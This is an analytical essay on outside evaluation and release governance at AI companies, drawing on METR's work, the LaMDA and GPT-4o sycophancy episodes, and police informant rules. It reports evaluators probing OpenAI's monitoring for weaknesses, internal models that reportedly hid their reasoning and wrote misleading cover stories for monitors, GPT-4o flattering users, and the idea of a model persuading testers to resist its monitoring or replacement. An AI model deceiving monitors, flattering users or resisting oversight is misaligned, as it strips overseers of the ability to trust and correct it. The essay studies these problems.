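Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore suppress an outside review of one of the worst dangers it assesses, although SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report. According to CNA, Anthropic will consider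 giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

Evaluators are not allowed to own shares in Anthropic or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR depends on access. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and one it stopped inviting would have little left to evaluate.

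METR has still published unwelcome findings. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the evidence in the February report. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR issued an updated review to cover them, so criticism from people without a vote had apparently led the company to revise its case. But the review appeared in May, three months after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered.

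Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison gives outside evaluators too much credit, because a bank examiner's agency can order a bank to stop what it is doing. At most AI companies, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything. They also point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding by statute only later.

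### What earlier evaluators saw

METR had already worked with developers on shorter assignments. The table compares them with the October agreement.

| Assignment | Evaluators | What they examined | What the company withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | METR | The most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning | Little that mattered to the conclusions, by METR's account |
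| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | METR | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Monitoring of internal agents at OpenAI, published October 2026 | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | The system that watches for misaligned behaviour | Some of the findings |
| Embedded work at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six METR employees | Models, incidents and safety practices | Customer data, privileged material and model architecture |

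According to METR, the two outsiders in the OpenAI pilot spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. A company has a sensible reason to hide a weakness in its monitors, since a future model might learn about it from the published report, but that reason should no longer apply once the company has fixed the weakness.

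The two larger METR assessments differ sharply in what the public got to see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In November METR had to write nearly the opposite. Anthropic took part in both, so their different subjects probably explain much of the difference. A company may be embarrassed by evidence that its agents misbehave, but its competitors could benefit from learning what speeds up its research.

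### The November assessment and its missing evidence

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's access let it include models the company hadn't released, so its estimate was 1.9 times, while the comparable estimate Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7.

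The evaluators saw benchmark scores for those models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. thezvi quotes METR's list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scope of the interviews was set in advance and excluded especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to supply relevant data.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's evaluators often, collected data for them and did some of the analysis. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject. Their help was probably indispensable, but METR was relying on employees of the company it was assessing. The farming analysts in Anthropic's trial showed how much a helpful adviser can affect a result through choices of method. METR reported that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

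METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the public version. This confirms the claim by Pistillo and colleagues that most of the decisive evidence is missing. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose only what access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

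Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the material was commercially sensitive, and it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." The second reason is serious, because publishing a passage that explained which technique had doubled the pace of research could worsen the risk METR was measuring. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which reason accounts for a particular cut. A reader in government could check without publishing anything, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

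The cuts weaken METR's influence over Anthropic's approvers, even though the approvers can presumably read all 100 pages. An evaluator with no vote can put pressure on a company mainly by telling the public what it found, and the public has to take most of this report on trust.

Pistillo and colleagues also write that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped from the scope midway. They don't explain who dropped it or why. Dropping the check is more serious than redacting its result, because it leaves METR with no answer to publish or to use in advising anyone privately.

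McCandlish says the assessment began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work. Under the October terms, Anthropic would have to fit each cut into a narrow category. Figures on staffing or agent spending don't obviously reveal a model's architecture, so METR might have been able to publish more of them, though that depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

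### When the evaluator disagrees with the approvers

METR also reviewed the August Risk Report, which Anthropic's approvers had signed. METR says it published a review of the section on misalignment on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. For the second, METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as KSL quotes it. People outside the company had therefore received a misleading picture, and only someone with inside access could have told them. This doesn't prove that the approvers were misinformed, since they had the private version too.

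Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she said Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic had told investors only that it may soon do so. If she is right, the company should already be getting outside reviews of any heavily redacted Risk Report. But Anthropic decides when it has reached the threshold, and McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands.

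Giving METR a vote would solve this problem but create others. An evaluator that could block a release would face pressure from investors and perhaps from governments, and employees might become more guarded around it. It would also share responsibility for every model it let through. Managers in Boulding's study found it hard to give up on products they had launched, and an evaluator might likewise find it hard to condemn a model it had approved.

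Rosenbacke and colleagues nevertheless want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a system, first by contract and later by law. A more modest power would be the right to delay a release for two weeks while the board reads the evaluator's objection. This would give METR some influence before the release without giving it a vote on approval.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk to them. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, the company dismissed all three. Mint reports both sides of the dispute.

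On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak and suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist and now at METR. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

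OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't its only reason for the dismissals.

All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove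 that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be mostly true, if the researchers used a forbidden channel but passed on no secrets. The case is awkward for outside evaluation because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so the two men were supposed to talk to each other. They did so on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal.

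The amount of access had already caused friction. Amelia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. After the dismissals, Korbak said colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but whether or not OpenAI was justified, the fear is easy to understand, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

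### How a confidentiality rule can stop a warning

Suppose an engineer learns that her company's next model will do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. She can't explain why this worries her without describing the design, which is secret, so a rule against discussing designs with outsiders also forbids her warning. She can ask for permission, but the manager who grants it may be responsible for the model. If she says nothing, an evaluator who can't see the architecture may not know what to ask.

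A rule like this can also discourage conversations it wasn't meant to cover. In a hypothetical year, employees would have 200 conversations with evaluators, of which two would leak a valuable secret and ten would contain a useful warning. If fear made people avoid half of these conversations at random, the company would on average prevent one leak and lose five warnings. The real ratio is unknown, and a company might reasonably think that one leaked design outweighs several warnings. Attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models this year and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

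Anthropic's agreement puts architecture off limits even to evaluators in the highest tier, and architecture is the subject that most worried the dismissed researchers. They had warned OpenAI about possible new architectures that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can read a model's raw reasoning might notice that the reasoning has become shorter or less informative, but only after the company has trained the model.

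A checklist could help. During a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR asked the company to complete one confirming assumptions that the assessment was likely to depend on. A developer could similarly state in writing whether its next model will show less of its reasoning than the last one, without describing the design. An executive who signed a false answer would be taking a considerable risk. However, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's responses, so this method too would leave the public relying on the evaluator.

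Clearer rules for staff would be easier to introduce. Korbak wants companies to specify how employees may interact with auditors. A company could name the evaluators who may hear confidential information, provide an approved channel for talking to them, and promise not to punish anyone who uses it in good faith.

### The White House Accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a fault has no legal power to make the company correct it.

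The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories send reports on the safety and security of their most capable models to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate those models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators can't block a release, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the act.

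Pistillo and colleagues write that the FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would set up independent verification organisations and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers.

| | Legal force | Who checks from outside | Who outside the company could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor | Nobody with legal power under the accord |
| EU code | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | The European Commission |
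| FRONTIER Act | A bill | Independent verification organisations | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

Neither the accord nor the code requires a company to use different people to test a model and approve its release. The code comes closest, because one way to comply with its rules on responsibility is to have an executive monitor how the company manages severe risks, as long as that executive doesn't also run research or product development. This keeps the job away from someone with a product to launch, but the same executive could still talk to the model every day and vote to release it.

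If a company adopted a stricter rule barring people from voting on a release if they had used the model beforehand, an auditor could check compliance from access logs, without seeing the model's architecture.

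## Three disputes between people who had used a model and people who decided

Access logs can show whether the people who vote on a release have used the model, but not whether keeping them away from it improves their decisions. Disputes between people who knew a model well and the people in charge of it offer some evidence on that. In 2022, a Google engineer with long experience of a model was almost certainly wrong about it. In 2025, testers at OpenAI were right and the company overruled them. A dispute at both OpenAI and Anthropic became public in November 2026, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell who is right.

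### An engineer who believed LaMDA was a person

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, for discriminatory language and hate speech. Tiku (2022) made the dispute public in a Washington Post article, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. According to the article, Lemoine was discussing religion with the chatbot when he noticed it talking about its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further. CNN (2022) reported that he exchanged thousands of messages with it.

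LaMDA changed Lemoine's mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which robots should protect their own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or human safety. He had thought the law turned robots into slaves. LaMDA asked him how a butler differs from a slave. When he replied that a butler gets paid, LaMDA said it didn't need money because it was an AI. He told Tiku that this level of self-awareness "led me down the rabbit hole". He was also becoming attached to LaMDA. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), a paper on human reasoning with AI, highlights a passage in which LaMDA says it likes and trusts him, and he promises to do everything he can to make sure others treat it well.

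In April 2022 Lemoine sent top executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", with some of these conversations in it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, investigated his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine says in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) that one of the vice-presidents laughed at him and told him Google didn't take souls seriously.

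He then began to act on LaMDA's behalf. He invited a lawyer to his house to talk to it. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his account that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and chose to retain this one. He also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it, but nobody replied. Google dismissed him in July.

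Google had a good reason to discount the transcripts. Curtis and Savulescu quote a spokeswoman as saying that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". When Lemoine let Tiku try the chatbot, she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. But if LaMDA adapts its answers to the user, his transcripts are no better evidence than hers. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) adds that Lemoine seldom made the claims about LaMDA's nature directly, and that mostly he posed them as questions or possibilities, or LaMDA produced them.

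Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted this way, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). A company should expect roughly one believer among that many users. If each of 300 people had a 0.5% chance of becoming convinced that a chatbot was a person, the chance that at least one of them would be convinced is about 78%. The chatbot doesn't need to be very good for this to happen. In the 1960s, the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quickly came to treat his program ELIZA as a confidant, though it was far cruder than LaMDA.

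Dividing the powers helped here because Lemoine could talk to LaMDA but couldn't decide what Google did with it. His attachment led him to bring in a lawyer and send an email, but it didn't set company policy. Agüera y Arcas had also talked to LaMDA, so the benefit didn't come from an information barrier. In an Economist article published two days before Tiku's, he wrote that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet. He still rejected Lemoine's claim, and knowing how convincing the conversations felt may have helped him judge it.

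People who only read about the conversations seem to have been harder to persuade. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. This fits niplav's assumption that someone a model has won over can't easily persuade others. But Lemoine was arguing for something most of his readers already thought absurd. A tester who reports that a model is ready for release would meet much less resistance.

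It is harder to say how well Google handled the objection. In a later account in YES! Magazine (2023), Lemoine says that Agüera y Arcas interpreted his data slightly differently but didn't disprove his hypothesis, and that the two had discussed experiments. Google says it reviewed his claims extensively. It also told Engadget that LaMDA had been through "11 distinct reviews" (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*), but those appear to be reviews of the system as a whole. Outside researchers were scornful. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine's claims to a dog hearing a gramophone and thinking its master was inside, according to Fortune (2022). An employee who later had a strange but correct impression of a model might well have remembered that scorn and kept quiet.

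Google had been considering whether to offer LaMDA to the public, and the internal dispute reportedly led executives to decide against it. If so, a tester with no authority influenced the decision without convincing anyone.

### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

The testers' complaint at OpenAI was much smaller, and it was correct. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review of the failure, describes how the company checked updates to the models in ChatGPT at the time. Staff ran automated tests of ability, behaviour and safety. Experienced model designers spent a lot of time talking to each new version, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

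The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

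The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. The company decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

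| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model's behaviour is not acceptable; late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
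| Friday 2 May | It publishes the review and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach many of them.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the vibe checks on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test (Willison (2025) quotes the review at length). That is right, but the users in the A/B test had talked to the model too. The model had learned to please people, so their approval was partly a symptom of the fault. OpenAI followed the users who enjoyed the model over a smaller group who were uneasy about it.

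The warning reached the people who decided, and the review says they weighed it against the other results. It doesn't name them or say whether they had tried the model themselves. Separating the two roles did some harm, because the testers could report their unease but couldn't delay the launch. The rules contributed too, since the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a complaint about the model's personality didn't count as a reason to stop. If the deciders had received only scores, they wouldn't have heard the complaint.

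Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it was. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers express unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If testers express unease about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault then rises from 5% to about 17%. That is too low to justify abandoning the update, but it would justify another week of testing. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year, so a week's delay would have done little harm.

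Afterwards, the company changed its launch rules. It said problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Testers gained influence but still have no vote, since the same unnamed people judge whether an impression is serious enough to block a launch. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after researchers raised concerns is consistent with these promises.

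### Employees who doubt that unreleased models are safe

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The report, published by Axios on 24 November, relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

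Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who understood the implications of a release said they feared executives would put profits first, and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

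Mills names none of the employees and doesn't say how many came from each company or how many had used the models. Some of the people she interviewed about whether to train new models worked elsewhere. Two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. She also doesn't name the models the employees consider unsafe to release, so outsiders can't compare the claims with published test results. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

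But the sources had good reasons to stay anonymous, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in September. Those who own shares in their company were also speaking against their own financial interest. Some of what they said matches their leaders' public statements. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

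These public statements make it harder to see what the two sides disagree about. An executive described as "out of touch" may not have been shown the worst test results, or she may have read them all and decided that the company should carry on. More contact with testers and the model would help in the first case but change little in the second, where the company would need someone with the power to stop her.

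The employees could also be wrong. According to Mills, recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' own researchers, and a person who has just watched a model do something astonishing may overestimate how dangerous it is. There is no release decision yet, so it is too early to judge either side or to say whether the separation between them has helped.

If companies kept their strongest models internal, staff would still use them every day, but there would be no public release, which is where the companies' approval rules are clearest. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Another option, according to Business Today, is to offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

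### Two opposite mistakes

People deciding whether to release a model can make a mistake by trusting a user whose judgement the model has distorted, or by ignoring a user who has noticed something real. Suppose testers' impressions of a model conflict with its test scores 100 times, and the testers are right in 20 of those cases. The table shows how many mistakes of each kind result from three ways of responding to the testers.

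| What the deciders do | Mistaken impressions they follow (out of 80) | Correct impressions they ignore (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow half of all impressions | 40 | 10 |
| Follow one in ten | 8 | 18 |
| Investigate, then follow 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the mistaken ones | 16 | 4 |

Deciders who go from following half of the impressions to following one in ten will follow 32 fewer mistaken impressions but ignore eight more correct ones. They end up worse off if ignoring a correct impression does more than four times as much harm as following a mistaken one. That could easily be true of warnings about a model, because following a mistaken warning usually causes a delay, while ignoring a correct one can mean releasing a dangerous model.

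A barrier between users and deciders tends to produce this kind of across-the-board scepticism. Deciders who have never used the model have trouble telling a vague but serious complaint from a fussy one. The barrier exists because people who talk to the model may no longer be reliable, and deciders can use that reason to dismiss any tester who objects. A release committee sceptical enough to make niplav's barrier work would probably also doubt a whisperer whose warning was right.

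A company can partly avoid the trade-off by discounting praise and taking warnings seriously, since a person who has grown fond of a model will mostly praise it. In April 2025 this would have led OpenAI to discount the A/B test and listen to its testers. But attachment can also produce warnings. A model might persuade a tester to object to its monitoring, or to the successor about to replace it. Lemoine, for example, was pleading for LaMDA's welfare and didn't argue for or against its release. Deciders would also release very little if they obeyed every warning.

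Investigating each impression before accepting or rejecting it does better on both counts than following half of them. But it takes time, and deciders in a hurry have little reason to do it unless a rule requires them to.

### A written duty to answer objections

One such rule would let anyone who had tested a model file an objection before its release. Whoever approves the release would have to reply in writing before deciding, and the board would receive both documents. The reply would have to rely on evidence that the objection hadn't called into question. The deciders would keep all their authority and could still avoid using the model, since they would only need to exchange documents with the testers.

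Google's managers could have answered Lemoine with a simple test in which several people asked LaMDA whether it was a person, some neutrally, some expecting a yes and some expecting a no. If its answers matched what each person expected, the transcripts would prove very little. Lemoine might not have accepted this, because he said he based his opinions about LaMDA's personhood on his religious beliefs. Google would have reached the same decision, but the 200 colleagues who received his email could have read the reasons for it.

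The rule would probably have made the most difference to the GPT-4o update. If a tester had objected that the model was too agreeable, OpenAI couldn't have replied that users liked it, because people tend to like being agreed with. The testers' actual complaint was too vague to rule out that reply, so someone would first have had to ask them for examples. A tester who looked for five conversations that felt wrong might have noticed that the model took her side in all of them. That would have taken about a day, and OpenAI could then have tested for sycophancy before the launch instead of after it.

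For the unreleased models of 2026, the rule would replace some anonymous complaints with a record of objections. A board member could count the objections, check how many came from people who had used the models, and see which ones the executives had answered badly. The board member could also see whether the executives had never heard about the worst results or had heard and disagreed.

Staff who fear for their jobs might not sign an objection, so the company would need someone trusted, perhaps an embedded evaluator, to file it without their names. Busy executives might also have an AI model draft their replies to objections. At Anthropic that model would probably be Claude, so a tester who warned that a new version of Claude hides its reasoning could receive a reply written by Claude.

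## Police informants and crisis negotiation

Police forces have relied for decades on officers who talk to people with good reasons to mislead them. An informant's handler meets someone who is often a criminal and may want money, revenge or a lighter sentence. A siege negotiator may spend hours building trust with an armed man. In both jobs, other officers make the most serious decisions. With informants, this separation mainly protects the informant's life and makes it harder for a criminal to corrupt an officer, while in a siege it mainly gains time.

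### Handler, controller and authorising officer

British law calls an informant a covert human intelligence source, a term that also covers undercover officers. Under section 29 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a police force must have one officer who deals with the source day to day and another who oversees how the source is used. The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) calls these two the handler and the controller. Under the code, the authorising officer, who approves the use of the source, must be a different person from both.

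| Role | Contact with the informant | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Handler | Regular | Directs the informant, records what they say and looks after their safety |
| Controller | Occasional, for example when the police pay the informant | Supervises the handler |
| Authorising officer | None required | Approves, renews or cancels the use of the informant |
| Senior investigating officer | Normally none | Decides what to do with the information |

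The authorising officer's job is the closest to approving a model's release, and it depends heavily on the handler's account. The act requires someone to keep a record of the informant's work, but this doesn't have to be a separate person, and under the code the handler writes down what the informant says. The handler, who is the officer most exposed to the informant, therefore produces much of the evidence about them.

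The code partly corrects for this. An application to use an informant must take account of information that weakens the case. Approval normally lasts twelve months, and the authorising officer must consider a review of the informant's work before renewing it. Once an undercover police officer's deployments on the same operation total more than twelve months, a chief constable must approve any extension, and a judicial commissioner from outside the police must agree first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule requiring outside approval after long contact with a model.

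Sir Jonathan Murphy, a former chief constable of Merseyside, handled informants and later approved their use. In *Statement of Sir Jonathan Michael Murphy, QPM, DL* (2020), written for an Australian royal commission, he argues that authorising officers must know enough to challenge handlers and controllers. Before the act, he says, they often lacked the training to do this. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but were unlikely to be informed. Before approving the riskiest operations, Murphy asked officers to brief him in person, so he could question the people who knew the source without meeting the source.

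Murphy also describes how specialist units keep a handler from thinking of an informant as their own. One officer recruits the informant and another may manage them afterwards. He dismisses the claim that a source "will only talk to me" as a myth. He wants limits on how long officers stay in this work, because familiarity grows with time, but admits that the work takes experience to do well. Niplav's rules for designated staff face the same trade-off.

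### From a tip to a search

The sterile corridor is a rule that officers who handle an informant must not run any investigation that uses the informant's information. *Victoria Police's conduct*, by the Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants, explains how the rule was supposed to work in the Australian state of Victoria, whose police had studied the British system. Only a specialist unit would meet the informant. It would pass on "sanitised" information, so that investigators couldn't tell who had supplied it and might not even know it came from an informant.

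An invented British case shows the steps:

1. A delivery driver tells her handler that a gang will move guns out of a garage on Friday. She heard it from the gang leader's cousin.
2. The handler writes this down and notes that few people know about the garage, so a police raid could expose her.
3. The controller compares the tip with the unit's other intelligence and decides how much the unit can safely pass on.
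4. The unit sends the senior investigating officer a report without the driver's name or the cousin's. A grade indicates that the source is reliable but has the information secondhand.
5. The investigating officer decides whether to search the garage, watch it or wait. Any questions for the driver go back through the unit.
6. Separately, the authorising officer considers whether the driver has come too close to armed criminals for the police to keep using her.

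The investigating officer judges the evidence about the garage, and the authorising officer decides whether to keep relying on the driver as an informant. An AI company's approvers make something like both decisions at once, because they judge the evidence and decide whether to keep relying on the model that produced some of it.

Removing the driver's name makes her information harder to assess. Suppose the investigating officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the guns are there. The officer also thinks an informant would report them 80% of the time if they were there and 20% if they weren't. One report raises the probability to 80%, and a second from an independent informant raises it to about 94%. But if the second report comes from the same driver repeating the same rumour, the probability should stay at 80%. Unless the unit warns them, an officer who can't tell whether the reports come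 from one informant or two may count the same rumour twice.

Many police reports can come from a single informant. The Royal Commission's *Volume III* (2020) describes a Victorian informant, recorded as a law clerk, whose information produced 27 reports for an investigating taskforce. Police laid charges based at least partly on that information. A release committee could make a similar mistake if it treated five favourable reports as independent evidence when the testers had all accepted the same explanation from the model.

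### John Connolly and James "Whitey" Bulger

The rules address a danger that the FBI's Boston office demonstrated for years. James "Whitey" Bulger led a violent gang in the city while he was an informant. John Connolly, an agent who had grown up in the same neighbourhood, began handling him in 1975. Connolly's squad investigated organised crime, so Bulger's information also helped Connolly's career. Bulger informed on the Italian Mafia, whose local members were his rivals.

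Connolly protected Bulger in return. He warned Bulger about a coming indictment, and Bulger fled and stayed free for 16 years. In 2002 a federal jury convicted Connolly of racketeering and obstruction of justice, partly for that warning. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted him of second-degree murder over the 1982 killing of John Callahan, a businessman. Prosecutors said Connolly had warned Bulger that Callahan might implicate him. In 2013 a jury found that Bulger had taken part in 11 murders.

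John Morris, Connolly's supervisor, was supposed to be watching him but later admitted taking $7,000 from Bulger. In British terms, the informant had won over both his handler, Connolly, and the controller, Morris. Murphy warns about controllers who get too close to handlers, and about police forces that never question an officer who produces good results. He thinks everyone involved should keep asking "who is running who".

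Having a more senior official meet the informant didn't solve the problem either. In 1980 Lawrence Sarhatt, the head of the Boston office, met Bulger to help decide whether to keep him as an informant. Sarhatt doubted that Bulger had told him the whole story, but the office kept Bulger on. Massachusetts state police already suspected that someone had tipped Bulger off about a microphone they had hidden in a garage. An outside investigation of that leak would probably have helped Sarhatt more than another conversation with Bulger.

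The US Justice Department tightened its rules on informants in 2001, partly because of the Boston scandal. Four years later, its Inspector General reviewed 120 informant files from 12 FBI field offices and found that agents had broken at least one rule in 87% of them. A single lapse was enough to count, so few of the cases probably resembled Bulger's. But the lapses included inadequate reviews of informants' suitability and failures to authorise or report their crimes properly, and those checks would have mattered a great deal in Boston.

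Murphy has seen British officers treat risk assessments as forms to complete. Some handlers recorded information that clearly pointed to a new danger but did not update the assessment. An AI company could have the same problem if a tester's notes described a new behaviour while the summary for the approvers still used last month's wording.

### When separation becomes an excuse

Victoria Police formally had a sterile corridor, but still had one of Australia's worst policing scandals. Nicola Gobbo, a criminal defence barrister in Melbourne, informed on her own clients. The force registered her as an informant three times, and she supplied the most information between 2005 and 2009. A 2004 force review, released by the Royal Commission into the Management of Police Informants (2020), had warned that poor management of informants could corrupt officers and recommended managing high-risk informants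 separately from investigations. The force set up a specialist unit to do so.

The separation soon broke down. Gobbo kept dealing directly with investigators because she represented people they were investigating. Handlers gave her information about her clients when investigators asked them to, and senior officers responsible for the investigations became involved in using her as an informant. More than 100 police officers and staff knew about her role, but none reported concerns to the force's ethics department or an outside body. Several officers later argued that knowing their superiors were aware had reassured people lower down.

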